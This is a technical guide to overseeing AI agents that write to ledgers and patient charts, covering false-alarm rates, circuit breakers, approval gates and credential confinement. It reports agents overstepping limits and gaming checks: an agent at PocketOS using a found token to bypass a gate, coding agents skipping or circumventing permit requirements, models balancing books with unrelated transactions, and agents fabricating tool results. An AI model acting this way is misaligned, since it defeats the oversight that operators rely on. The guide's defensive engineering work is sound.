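When errors are rare, most of a check's flags can be false alarms, even if it catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags only 5% of correct postings. In the running example, 20 of the 2,000 daily postings are wrong, and the check flags 18 of them. It also flags 99 of the 1,980 correct postings, so only 18 of its 117 flags, or about 15%, are real errors.

If the team cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, the check produces about 20 false alarms and 38 flags in total, of which 48% are real. The general formula is:

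*share of flags that are real* = *d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of writes that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong writes that the check flags, and *f* is the share of correct writes that it flags. The table changes one quantity at a time.

| Case | True flags a day | False alarms a day | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 18 | 99 | 15% |
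| The check flags 1% of correct postings | 18 | 20 | 48% |
| The check catches every wrong posting | 20 | 99 | 17% |
| The agent gets 0.1% of postings wrong | 1.8 | 100 | 2% |
| The agent gets 16% of postings wrong | 288 | 84 | 77% |

Catching every error barely changes the share of flags that are real errors, because false alarms still greatly outnumber them. When errors are rare, the false-alarm rate matters most. In the running example, the check could flag no more than about 0.9% of correct postings if half of its flags are to be real.

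A better agent also makes each flag less likely to mark a real error. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, a reviewer goes through about 57 flags for each real error, instead of six or seven. A team that upgrades its agent should therefore reconsider its checks, even if they worked well before.

False alarms also add up across checks. Ten checks that each flag 1% of correct postings will together flag 9.6% of them (1 − 0.99^10) if their false alarms are independent. That is about 189 false alarms a day, nearly twice as many as in the original example. Before adding a check, a team should ask how many errors the new check would catch that the existing ones miss.

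To use the formula, a company has to measure *d*, which is difficult because nobody sees the missed errors. In the running example, only 2 of the 1,883 unflagged postings are wrong, so a random sample of 100 would contain no errors about 90% of the time. It's easier to put known errors into a test copy of the ledger and count how many the check flags, although the check may catch invented errors more often than the agent's own.

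### Using drug tolerance to sharpen an allergy check

Drug allergy alerts show how extra information might reduce false alarms. When a clinician orders a drug, the hospital's software checks it against the patient's recorded allergies and warns of any match. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) analysed all 101,492 such alerts that prescribers at a large Alabama hospital received in 2023. People placed these orders, but the same rules would apply to an agent that proposes orders.

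Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the allergy record. The others concerned related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the warning, which may mean they could tolerate it.

However, the 70% includes doses given before anyone recorded the allergy, and one of those doses may have caused the reaction that led to the record. A more useful figure is the 52% of alerts in which the patient had received the drug after the allergy was recorded. Suppressing all of these would leave about 48,700 of the 101,492 alerts.

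The study doesn't show that this would be safe. Masud and colleagues presumed that patients had tolerated the earlier doses without confirming this from the charts, and they didn't test what would happen if the software suppressed the alerts. The clinicians' responses don't show it either, because clinicians overrode almost 99% of the alerts whether or not the patient had received the drug before. The rule would probably lower *f*, but nobody knows how much it would also lower *d*.

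Masud and colleagues also suggest less drastic changes, such as mentioning the earlier doses in the alert or showing the warning without interrupting the order. They propose filters for drugs such as vancomycin, an antibiotic that can cause a reaction even in patients who have tolerated it before.

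## Build the breaker: when to trip, what to stop, how to restart

A check that flags an invoice posting can keep that posting out of the ledger without stopping anything else. In the running example, a breaker that halted the agent on every flag would stop it 117 times a day, about once every 17 writes or every four minutes, and 85% of those stops would be for correct postings. A flag should therefore block only the write it applies to, and the breaker should trip on patterns across many writes.

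The patterns matter because the check misses some errors. Suppose the agent starts misreading a common invoice layout and the flag rate jumps from about 6% to 40%. Given how often the check catches errors and raises false alarms, about 41% of the postings must be wrong. The check would stop nine in ten of these, but about 82 a day would still reach the ledger, compared with two on a normal day. Reviewers would also face 800 flags a day, which would take 53 hours to review.

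### Closed, open and half-open

Microsoft describes a software breaker with three states for programs that call a remote service. While the breaker is *closed*, requests go through and the breaker counts recent failures. If the count passes a threshold within a set period, the breaker *opens* and every request fails immediately. When a timer runs out, the breaker becomes *half-open* and lets a few requests through as a test. It closes if enough of them succeed and opens again if any fails.

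A breaker for production records can use the same states with different rules:

| State | What happens to a new write | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | It takes effect if it passes the checks, and the breaker counts any flag. | A trip condition opens the breaker. |
| Open | The breaker holds it in a queue. | A person who has found the cause starts the probes. |
| Half-open | It stays in the queue unless it is one of the few probes, which a reviewer compares with the source document before they take effect. | Enough correct probes close the breaker, and too many wrong ones open it again. |

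A timer works for a remote service, which may recover by itself within a minute. An agent that misreads an invoice layout will still misread it a minute later, so a person should decide when to start the probes. A person also needs to review the probes. A program can detect when a service call returns an error, but a ledger accepts most wrong postings without returning an error.

The usual defaults, which protect services from overload, don't suit records either. Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker*, the documentation for a Java library, lists a threshold of 50% failures in the last 100 calls, then a 60-second wait and ten probes. *HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for language-model agents, uses a threshold of 50% of the last 20 requests, then a ten-second wait and one probe. With a 50% threshold over 100 writes, the invoice agent could run with 40% of its writes flagged for about half a day before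 the breaker tripped.

An open breaker can let some work proceed instead of holding everything. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a breaker for agents that coordinate hospital discharges and referrals. When it trips, it lowers the agent's autonomy and sends the remaining tasks to people. This works if people can handle the volume. The invoice agent proposes far more postings than people can review, so most would have to wait in a queue.

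### What should trip it

The flag rate reveals only some failures. The table lists five signals, with invented limits for the invoice agent.

| Signal | Example of a trip condition | A failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 15 flags in the last 100 writes | The agent misreads a common layout. |
| Writes per minute | More than 20, when four is normal | The agent submits the same work in a loop. |
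| Total value | Postings worth twice the usual daily total | The agent adds a zero to large invoices. |
| Repeated failure on one record | Three flags for the same invoice | The agent varies a posting until it passes. |
| Check outage | No verdict within 30 seconds | The check has crashed. |

In Podala Narasimha's design for agents that manage servers, the breaker opens and a person takes over after repeated failed attempts to fix the same object, after the policy rules repeatedly block the agent's actions, or when a change doesn't improve the signal that prompted it. His example is an agent that keeps restarting a program when the fault is in a database the program depends on. He considers such loops the most likely harm in practice because they require no attacker.

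The first two conditions transfer easily to ledgers and charts. Some evidence supports tripping early on repeated failure. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) tested agents whose actions a verifier could refuse and found that they either recovered on the first attempt or got stuck in a loop. The third condition is less reliable for a ledger. Some models in AccountingBench made the balances match by using unrelated transactions, so an improved balance may come from a wrong entry.

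Budgets are a simpler way to limit the harm. Podala Narasimha limits each agent and session's tool calls, changes per period and spending. Ugbomeh (2026), in *Algorithmic Circuit Breakers*, combines such budgets with a risk score that can allow, pause or halt an agent. In his sample code, the score's halt threshold of 0.80 has no effect, because signs of leaked passwords or keys halt the agent separately and the remaining signals add up to at most 0.75. Without suspicious instructions in the text, the score stays below 0.55, short of the pause level of 0.60, however many records the agent changes, so only the budgets would stop it. A team should therefore test each trip condition with writes that ought to trigger it.

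### Working out one threshold

Suppose the breaker trips when 15 of the last 100 writes have flags. On a normal day, 5.85% of writes get a flag, so 100 writes contain about six on average. If every write has the same independent chance of a flag, the chance of 15 or more in a given 100 is

*P* = Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.0585^*k* × 0.9415^(100 − *k*), summed over *k* from 15 to 100

This comes to about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,400. A moving window, such as the one in Resilience4j, drops the oldest write and adds the newest each time, so the breaker has a new chance to trip on every write. A standard approximation that allows for the overlap between windows gives one false trip about every 11 working days. Checking each day's writes in 20 separate blocks of 100 would instead give about one every 70 working days.

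If the flag rate jumps to 40%, each new write adds 0.4 flags to the window on average, and the write that drops out removes 0.0585. The count has to rise from 5.85 to 15, so the number of writes before a trip is about

(15 − 5.85) / (0.4 − 0.0585) ≈ 27

This takes six or seven minutes. About 11 of the 27 postings are wrong, and roughly one of those 11 gets past the check into the ledger.

| Flags in the last 100 writes that trip the breaker | False trips | Writes before a trip at a 40% flag rate |
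|---|---|---|
| 12 | about one a day | 18 |
| 15 | about one every 11 working days | 27 |
| 20 | less than one in ten years | 41 |

Raising the threshold from 15 to 20 removes nearly all the false trips and lets through less than one extra wrong posting in a sudden failure. But the breaker takes longer to detect smaller problems. If the flag rate rises only to 10%, which means the agent is making about six times as many errors as usual, a threshold of 15 would usually trip the same day, while a threshold of 20 would take most of a week.

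Invoices from one supplier often arrive together and fail for the same reason, so real flags aren't independent and false trips will be more common than the table shows. The team can test a threshold on past writes, or run the breaker for a few weeks in a mode that records measurements without stopping anything (METRICS_ONLY in Resilience4j). It should also check how the breaker behaves at startup. By default, Resilience4j doesn't calculate a failure rate until it has recorded 100 calls, so if the count starts from zero each morning, the invoice agent could work for 24 minutes before the breaker can trip.

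### How much to stop

A single breaker for all postings will hold every supplier's invoices when one supplier changes its form. Microsoft similarly warns that if a database is divided into parts that can fail separately, a breaker that combines their errors may block requests to the healthy parts and let requests through to the broken one.

A narrower breaker, such as one for a single supplier, needs its own trip condition because a supplier may send only a few invoices a day. Suppose the company stops a supplier's postings after three flags in a row. At the normal flag rate, three independent writes will all get flagged about once in 5,000 tries, so the rule would wrongly stop some supplier at most once every two or three working days. These false trips are more frequent than the main breaker's, but each one delays only one supplier's invoices.

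If the problem spreads, the breaker's scope can widen from one record to one supplier or customer, then to one operation, such as posting invoices, and finally to everything the agent can write. If five suppliers' breakers are open at once, the fault is probably in the agent, and the company should stop all invoice postings. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes similar steps for markets in which many agents trade, from limiting a few fast-moving agents to pausing all non-essential activity.

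A full stop is appropriate if the agent may be following an attacker's instructions or has tried to make a forbidden write. Podala Narasimha recommends a single, rehearsed action that revokes the agent's credentials, shuts it down, cuts off its network access and ends its sessions. Someone must also have the authority to take that action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the power to suspend a whole class of agents as a right with a specific holder, so the company should know who holds it at night and on weekends.

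Copies of an agent that run at the same time need a shared count of their writes. By default, Resilience4j keeps its breakers in one program's memory. If five copies each count only their own writes, they could make about 135 writes instead of 27 before all five breakers trip. Writes already in progress may also finish after the trip, since Resilience4j lets 20 simultaneous calls proceed even if the window holds only 15.

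### Writes that the breaker catches in the middle

When the breaker holds a write, the agent needs a clear reply. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes agents that invent a result when a tool call fails. The reply should say that the posting is in a queue, that the ledger hasn't changed and that the agent shouldn't try again. The software should also pause any steps that depend on the posting, such as an email telling the supplier that the invoice is ready for payment.

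Microsoft suggests that an open breaker can keep a journal of requests and replay them once the service is available. When those requests are writes to records, replaying them all could repeat the errors that caused the trip, and the ledger may have changed while they were waiting. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, re-evaluates a deferred action against the current policy and state before letting it proceed. The invoice breaker should likewise rerun the checks and drop any posting that staff have since made by hand.

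The breaker should stop the agent only between complete entries, because stopping between the debit and the credit of one entry leaves the ledger unbalanced. *Cordon* (2026) applies this idea to whole tasks. Its software records changes that it can reverse and holds outside effects, such as messages, until it has validated the task as a unit. If validation fails, the software reverses the changes and does not release the outside effects. For a long batch, such as an import of 500 invoices, it makes more sense to treat each invoice as a unit and record which ones are complete.

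Retries can also create duplicates. If the connection fails just after the ledger accepts a posting, the agent receives an error even though the posting succeeded. An *idempotency key* is an identifier that makes a retried write take effect only once. The ledger stores the key with the first posting and ignores any later posting with the same key.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested such retries in a simulator. One of the two tasks was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the simulator had received them, and an agent that simply tried again created duplicates in 76% of the invoice runs. With idempotency keys and a check for whether the first attempt had worked, the share fell to 20%.

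Checking seems to have mattered more than retrying. In a separate comparison using the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried completed 80% of its runs, compared with 72% for one that retried when the check found nothing. The difference is small and comes from only one task at one fault level, but it suggests that a failed write can often go to the queue without another attempt.

Mansoor and colleagues build the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time period. If a program recalculates this key after a halt of several hours, the time period will have changed and the ledger will accept the posting as new. A small change to the invoice's description would also produce a different key. It is safer to base the key on the supplier and invoice number and to store it with the held write.

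Some receiving systems don't support keys. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a local record of the request can't make up for this. The agent's software then has to check the ledger for the posting before sending it again, and a duplicate can still get through if two attempts arrive almost together.

### Five ways a breaker stops protecting the records

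A crashed check produces no flags, so a breaker that counts only flags will stay closed. The remedy is to treat a missing verdict as a refusal, as Faramesh does when it finds no valid record of a decision. This doesn't help if the check keeps running but approves everything. To catch that, Wu and colleagues raise an alarm when rejections almost disappear. In the running example, 200 writes in a row without a flag would happen by chance only about once in six years, so the breaker could trip on that too. The team can find the fault sooner by sending the check a deliberately incorrect posting every few minutes, using a test copy of the ledger.

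Another common failure is a breaker that trips, closes and soon trips again. Microsoft warns that this happens if the breaker moves to half-open too quickly, and suggests lengthening the wait after each failed attempt. Longer waits work for an outage, but if the agent is at fault, two trips for the same reason probably mean that nobody has fixed the cause. The second restart should then require evidence of a fix.

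Slow drift is harder to notice. Suppose the agent's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. The check now raises about 134 flags a day instead of 117, and the threshold of 15 trips about every four working days instead of every 11. Staff might dismiss the extra trips as bad luck. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, explains that a test with a short memory misses such drift because each step looks normal compared with the last. He uses a *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time. For the invoice agent, a daily version could be

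*S* today = max(0, *S* yesterday + flags today − 125)

The 125 is the normal 117 plus an allowance of eight for random variation. At 134 flags a day, *S* rises by about nine a day and passes 30 on the fourth day. With the alarm set at 30, a false alarm would occur once in a year or two if the daily counts vary only by chance. The cumulative sum detects the drift about as fast as the threshold of 15, with far fewer false alarms.

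The team has to set the normal level from a period when the agent was working well. A threshold that adjusts itself to recent data, which Microsoft mentions, could rise along with the drift and never trip the breaker. The team also has to measure the normal level again after changing the model. When Dubey calibrated a monitor on one small model and applied it to another, the monitor raised alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. Wu and colleagues set a new baseline whenever the model, the policies or the clinical procedure changes.

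A breaker also fails if the agent can write by another route, such as a direct database connection or a nightly import. Railway's 48-hour delay failed at PocketOS for this reason. The control belongs in the system that receives the writes. In Podala Narasimha's design, the server that accepts changes enforces its own rules, which still apply if an agent uses a stolen token to bypass the main gateway. A company can get the same protection by allowing only the breaker's account to post to the ledger. It should then test this by opening the breaker and trying to post with the agent's credentials.

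Finally, staff may raise the threshold to end the interruptions. To address this, Wu and colleagues test a new threshold in *shadow mode*, where the system drafts actions but doesn't carry them out, and require clinicians to review the results. They also rerun stored cases to see which ones the new rule would newly allow or block. Their system has run only on test data, so nobody knows whether busy hospital staff would follow this procedure.

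Reducing the false alarms is usually better. If the check flagged 1% of correct postings instead of 5%, the breaker could trip at eight flags in 100 and would trip falsely only about once every 16 working days. It would also detect the misread layout after about 17 writes instead of 27.

### Working by hand and repairing the records

A two-hour halt leaves 500 postings in the queue, and people can't enter them all by hand. The company should decide in advance which ones can't wait, such as invoices due for payment that day. During the halt, staff post these from the original documents, because the agent's proposals may contain the error that caused the halt. They record each invoice number so that the queue doesn't post the same invoice again. They also need working logins and occasional practice, especially if the agent has done most of the posting for months.

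Other people look for wrong records that have already taken effect. The problem usually started before the breaker tripped, so the team needs to find the last good point, the latest time at which it can show that the agent was working correctly. Useful evidence includes the first flag of the same kind, the date a supplier changed its form and the time of the last update to the model or its instructions. If nothing explains the fault, the team can sample older postings until it reaches a period with a normal error rate.

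It then lists every write since that point, including those that raised no flag. After a four-day drift, that could be 8,000 postings, or more than 530 hours of review, so the team has to narrow the list by supplier, account or software version, which it can do only if the log recorded those details. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it. Someone who finds a bad record can then trace the payments and messages that depended on it. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed offered any way to roll back changes.

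In a ledger, the repair is a compensating entry. If the agent posted an invoice for 90,000 instead of 9,000, an accountant can reverse the full 90,000 and post the correct amount. A single adjustment of 81,000 would give the same balance but would be harder for an auditor to match to the invoice. If the accounts for that month have closed, the correction usually goes into the current month with a reference to the original entry.

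A program should prepare these reversals from the stored entries. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system that uses a language model to find each compensating action and its inputs, because the model can get them wrong. Each reversal also needs an idempotency key so that running the repair twice doesn't reverse the invoice twice.

Compensation can still fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* treats it as a separate operation, which may lack permission or depend on something that has changed. If other agents have been working on the same records, reversing one agent's changes may also require changes to their work, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). After the repair, the team should compare the ledger with the source documents again.

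Staff correcting a patient chart must preserve the original entry. Suppose the agent recorded the wrong dose and a doctor relied on it. If someone overwrites the dose, a later reader can't tell why the doctor acted as they did. Staff should mark the entry as wrong and add the correct one, with the time, the reason and the name of the person responsible. They also need to contact anyone who may have acted on the old entry, because those people may not see the correction.

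### How many probes before a restart

A few correct probes don't prove much. If the agent's true error rate is *e*, the chance that *n* probes in a row are correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with *n* clean probes:

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this formula for small medical trials where no patient has had a particular side effect. For more than about 30 cases, the result is close to 3/*n*, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls the rule of three. About 300 probes without an error are therefore needed to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

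| Clean probes in a row | Error rate they show, at most | Review time | Chance that the agent passes at its normal 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 40 minutes | 90% |
| 30 | 10% | 2 hours | 74% |
| 60 | 5% | 4 hours | 55% |
| 300 | 1% | 20 hours | 5% |

The last column shows why requiring 300 clean probes is a poor restart rule for this agent. Its normal error rate is 1%, so it would fail 95% of the time even after a complete repair. The company could instead require evidence that the error rate is below 5%, using a test that runs 93 probes and allows at most one error. This gives the same confidence as about 60 clean probes, but the repaired agent would pass 76% of the time. Reviewing the 93 probes would take about six hours.

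The probes also have to include the kind of write that failed. If one supplier's new form caused the trip, 300 correct postings from other suppliers don't show whether the agent can now read that form. Ten probes from the affected supplier are better evidence, because an agent that still got 41% of them wrong would get all ten right only about once in 200 tries. These calculations assume that the reviewer catches every error, so a second person should review at least some of the probes.

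Once the probes have passed, the agent should redo any queued postings it prepared while faulty, starting from the source document. Dubey tested a similar method on small models. Restarting failed runs from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts recovered 45% of them, compared with 16% for simply rerunning the task.

The company should also release the held postings gradually, since releasing 500 at once would exceed the limit on writes per minute and trip the breaker again. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) similarly restores traffic to a repaired tool over several successful calls to avoid overloading it. At eight postings a minute, twice the normal rate, the invoice agent would clear a two-hour backlog in about two hours while keeping up with new invoices.

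## Tie each approval to the exact write it covers

An approval gate protects the ledger only if the write that takes effect is the one the reviewer approved. This is hard to guarantee because the reviewer usually works in a different program from the ledger, and hours can pass between the approval and the write.

Suppose a supplier sends a letter about its new bank account, and the invoice agent proposes to update the supplier's record. This write always needs approval, and the gate handles it in six steps:

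1. The agent proposes the change.
2. The software saves the agent's state so that the agent can continue later.
3. A reviewer sees the change and the evidence for it.
4. The software records the decision.
5. The software checks that the decision still applies.
6. The write takes effect once.

Any of these steps can fail even if the reviewer pays attention and makes the right decision.

### Proposing the change and saving the agent's state

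The proposal should describe the write completely: the supplier, the operation, and the old and new account numbers. The software can then compute a *hash*, a short code that changes if any part of the proposal changes. If the approval includes the hash, it can't apply to a different account number. To change anything, the agent has to submit a new proposal.

While the proposal waits, the software has to store what the agent was doing. LangChain's *Interrupts*, part of the documentation for the agent framework LangGraph, explains that when the decision arrives, the framework restarts the interrupted step from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. If the step adds a "pending" entry to the ledger and then pauses, the ledger will contain two such entries after the approval. Developers can avoid this by putting every write after the pause or in a separate step.

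A single step can also pause for several decisions, and LangGraph matches the answers to the questions by order. Suppose the step asks about a supplier's address and then about its bank account. If the code skips the address question when it restarts, LangGraph will treat the reviewer's answer about the address as the answer about the bank account. When several branches of a workflow pause at the same time, LangGraph can match each answer to its question's ID instead, which is safer for any approval.

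An agent's instructions or tools may change while a proposal waits for approval. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's software for building agents, recommends storing a version marker with the saved state so that the program can resume the work with the matching version of the code.

### What the approval covers

The reviewer needs to see the old and new account numbers side by side, the supplier's letter and any flags. If the screen leaves out part of the write, the reviewer hasn't approved that part. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products, all for faults the vendors had fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, although nothing had changed since the decision. In one of these, the screen showed a command without some of its arguments. In the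 other five advisories, the approval stayed valid after a change that should have cancelled it, such as an edit to a script after someone had approved running it. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern the same product, so they illustrate these faults but don't show how common they are.

Payment law already requires an approval to closely match what it authorises. Under *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and any change to either invalidates the authentication code. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, has a similar rule for electronic prescriptions of controlled drugs. The software must prevent changes to key details once the prescriber has marked the prescription as ready for signing.

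An approval is harder to tie to a batch of writes than to a single write. The European Banking Authority explains that the authentication code for a batch of payments must be specific to the total amount and the payees, but swapping the amounts of two payees would change neither. An approval for a batch of postings should therefore cover a hash of the full list.

Some software lets one decision cover much more than the reviewer saw. OpenAI's software limits an approval to a single call by default, but a developer can extend it to every later call to the same tool in that run. According to the JavaScript version of OpenAI's guide *Human in the loop*, one approval can also cover a sequence of actions on a computer screen, such as moving the pointer and clicking.

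The decision record should include the reviewer's name, the time, the hash, the evidence shown to the reviewer on the screen and the version of the approval policy. If the reviewer edits the proposal, the record should also include the original, the edit and the result.

### Approvals that go stale

An approval can be correct when the reviewer gives it and wrong by the time the write happens. Santos-Grueiro tested this with LangChain's approval software and five language models. In 23 runs, something the approval depended on changed before the write, and LangChain applied all 28 waiting writes without checking again. With an added check at the time of the write, it refused all 28.

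One write can also invalidate the approval of another in the same batch. In another test, each of the five models proposed two changes to one support ticket, and a person approved both when the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second would alter a version the reviewer had never seen. LangChain applied the second change anyway with all five models.

A common safeguard is to store the record's version number with the approval and refuse the write if the number has changed. This doesn't detect a withdrawn approval, because withdrawing it doesn't change the record. The software therefore has to find a single approval that is both active and for the current version. Suppose a reviewer approves a change to version 7 of a supplier's record. Someone then updates the record to version 8, and the reviewer approves the change again but later withdraws the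 second approval. A program that checks separately for an active approval and for an approval of version 8 will find both, because the first approval is still active and the withdrawn one was for version 8.

The check also has to be part of the same database operation as the write. If a program checks the approval and then writes, someone can withdraw the approval in between. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a separate check stopped writes whose approval had already been withdrawn but missed withdrawals that came just after the check. A database can prevent this by changing the account number only if the version and the approval still match at the moment of the write.

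When the approvals are in a different system from the ledger, one database operation can't cover both. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a short-lived, single-use permit. The approval system issues it for one exact write, and the ledger uses it up when it applies the write. If the reviewer withdraws the approval after the system issues the permit, the write can still go through until the permit expires.

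This process took about 50 milliseconds in the tests, which hardly matters after a review of several minutes. Refused writes are a bigger problem. When 16 programs tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its write changed the version number that the other 15 depended on. In the same way, updating a supplier's phone number could block an approved change to its bank account. The team can reduce these refusals by listing the fields that each approval depends on, but if it leaves out a field that matters, the system will accept the approval even after that field has changed.

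### How long an approval should last

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how quickly approvals expire in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a program that assigns jobs to computers. Of the approvals that were correct when given, between 3.4% and 24.7% were wrong eight simulator steps later. These numbers don't carry over to ledgers or charts, where conditions change at different speeds, but the method for setting an expiry time might:

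*time until expiry* = *margin* / *recent change per unit of time*

The margin is the distance between the current value and the limit that would make the write unacceptable. Suppose a reviewer approves a payment on condition that the account keeps a reserve of 50,000. The payment would leave 62,000, so the margin is 12,000. If the balance has recently been moving by about 3,000 an hour, the approval should expire after four hours. The four hours start when the software reads the balance, which may be well before the reviewer clicks "approve". Shraga and colleagues also set a maximum duration, so that an approval doesn't last indefinitely just because nothing has changed lately.

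With this rule, the share of approvals that had become wrong fell to between 0 and 1.8%. Some of the improvement may have come from blocking more writes, including good ones. The formula also depends on the near future resembling the recent past. One large payment can use up the margin in a second, so the software still has to check the balance at the time of the write.

### Guarded commits

In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose a design that makes approval a condition of the write. Its two main parts are an approval ledger, where the software can add records but can't change or delete them, and an *adapter*, a program that holds the only credential for the write. The agent can ask the adapter to change the bank account but can't change it directly.

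The adapter makes the change only if four conditions hold:

- **The workflow went through the right gate.** A plan lists the approvals required on each path, and a record of the path actually taken must include them. If small invoices need a clerk's approval and large ones a manager's, a clerk's approval doesn't allow a large invoice.
- **The policy is the right one.** The software fixes the version of the approval policy and the visible part of the approval ledger when the workflow starts, and the decision must use both.
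- **The content is the same.** The hash of the write matches the hash in the approval. If the reviewer edited the proposal, the write must match the edited version.
- **Any shortcut was allowed.** If the approval comes from an earlier decision or an automatic rule, it must meet the policy's requirements for using one.

If the write fails after the software records the approval, the adapter retries it with an idempotency key based on the approval record. If the write succeeded but the approval record is missing, the software blocks further writes to the same target or requests a new review.

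None of the four conditions covers the current state of the outside world. If another payment reduces the balance after the approval, the policy, path and content are all still correct, so the adapter also needs the check for stale approvals.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of the design separately. They wrote 999 artificial workflow plans, some with a missing gate, the wrong kind of gate or a gate on only some of the paths. Their program accepted every correct plan and rejected every faulty one. The test shows that the program works on the faults they anticipated, but not whether an agent could get around the adapter.

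Bindschaedler and colleagues also reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past decisions in public data. Most of the decisions were about machine translations of Wikipedia articles, and the rest were about code changes by AI agents and suggestions from a writing assistant. In all 252,386 cases with a stored document, the reconstructed hash matched the original. Existing data can therefore be enough to rebuild the document a decision was about. They claim only that the design is feasible. They didn't compare it with an approval system in use, and a valid approval record doesn't show that the reviewer was right.

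### Reusing an earlier decision

Reviewers would have less work if the software could apply an earlier decision to an identical case. The guarded-commit design allows this only if the policy version is the same, the cases match on a *key* (a set of details that must be identical), and the earlier reviewer's authority is still sufficient. The software also writes a new approval record that points to the original decision. This record can't point to another reused decision, which prevents long chains of approvals that nobody has reviewed.

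Bindschaedler and colleagues used the public data to estimate how many reviews this would save and how often the reused decision would differ from the one a person made. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Type of decision | Reviews avoided | Share of avoided reviews in which the person decided differently |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes by AI agents | 0.9% | about 4% |
| Machine translations | 16.8% | 32% |
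| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 38% |

People may decide identical cases differently, so a difference isn't necessarily an error, but the keys probably explain part of it. The key for writing suggestions included the preceding text and the prompt template but not the suggestion itself, so two cases with the same key could contain different suggestions. The translation key also left out the machine's draft. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that reuse is safe only if the key, or a separate check, covers everything relevant to the decision.

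They also tried a rule that skipped review for short, low-risk translations that passed some automatic checks. It avoided another 8.2% of reviews, but its decisions differed from the person's in about 63% of these cases. Because each record included the rule that produced the approval, they could trace the extra disagreements to this rule.

Reusing approvals works poorly for invoices. If the key includes the invoice number, no two cases match, so someone still has to approve each one. If the key leaves the number out, last month's approval of 1,500 in rent would also approve a second posting of the same invoice. Reuse would work better for a narrower decision, such as which account a supplier's freight charges belong to.

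### Keep the credential away from the agent

An agent that holds a credential for the ledger can write to it without going through the gate, as the agent at PocketOS did when it found a token in an unrelated file. Bindschaedler and colleagues call the remedy *credential confinement* and suggest three ways to achieve it:

- The software creates a short-lived token for one approved write and gives it only to the adapter.
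- Network rules block the agent's computer from reaching the ledger except through the adapter.
- The agent works in a sandbox from which it can send requests to the adapter but can't read the credential.

Coding tools often lack this separation. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and the network but typically run commands where the agent can reach the user's credentials.

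Written instructions are no substitute. In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, the developer Christopher Meiklejohn (2026) describes a gate for agents writing code for his music app. Every code change required a permit file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to evidence that it worked. The agents' instructions said in bold that the permit wasn't optional, but nine times agents skipped it, submitted a broken one or went around the gate.

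Meiklejohn first made the instructions more explicit. He then added a script to block any upload that lacked a permit, but it ran only if someone had installed it in that copy of the code, a step unrelated to the agent's task. The script also checked the files in the working folder, which could differ from the files in the upload. A later fix blocked everyone, because each upload updated the evidence file and the script then rejected the upload for containing a modified file.

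This is one developer's account, and he doesn't say how many changes followed the rules. But the agents ignored written rules, as agents did at PocketOS and Replit. A gate on the server that receives the code would have applied to every upload, whether or not anyone had installed a script.

The gate later worked as intended but still let through a change that took the app down. The change had a valid permit and passed its tests, but it left almost every page blank because no test had checked a fully loaded page. Reversing it through the gate would have taken about ten minutes, so Meiklejohn bypassed the gate and restored an earlier version directly at his hosting provider. A gate therefore needs an emergency route that only people can use. One option is an account limited to restoring earlier versions, with a review afterwards.

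### Approved writes that never happen

A gate also fails if an approved write isn't carried out. For example, a reviewer who approves a change to a supplier's account believes the record is up to date, but the next payment goes to the old account. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of approvals in agent software, tested for this failure and for writes that went ahead after a rejection.

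Deng and colleagues set up 100 situations in a simulated online shop and ran each one twice with three language models. Both runs began from the same state, but the customer approved the action in one and rejected it in the other. The researchers checked the shop's database to see what had happened, regardless of what the model said it had done. Both runs are necessary because an agent that never acts would pass every rejection test, and one that always acts would pass every approval test.

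They also tested six agent frameworks and a set of public workflows for the automation tool n8n. They found failures in three frameworks (CrewAI, Google ADK and Agno) and none in the other three (Mastra, OpenAI Agents SDK and LangGraph).

| What they tested | Failure | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | The agent didn't finish an approved task. | 7 of 300 |
| Three language models | The agent carried out a rejected action. | 0 of 300 |
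| CrewAI | An approved step never resumed. | 336 of 672 |
| Google ADK | One of two approved cancellations disappeared. | 3 of 3 tasks with each model |
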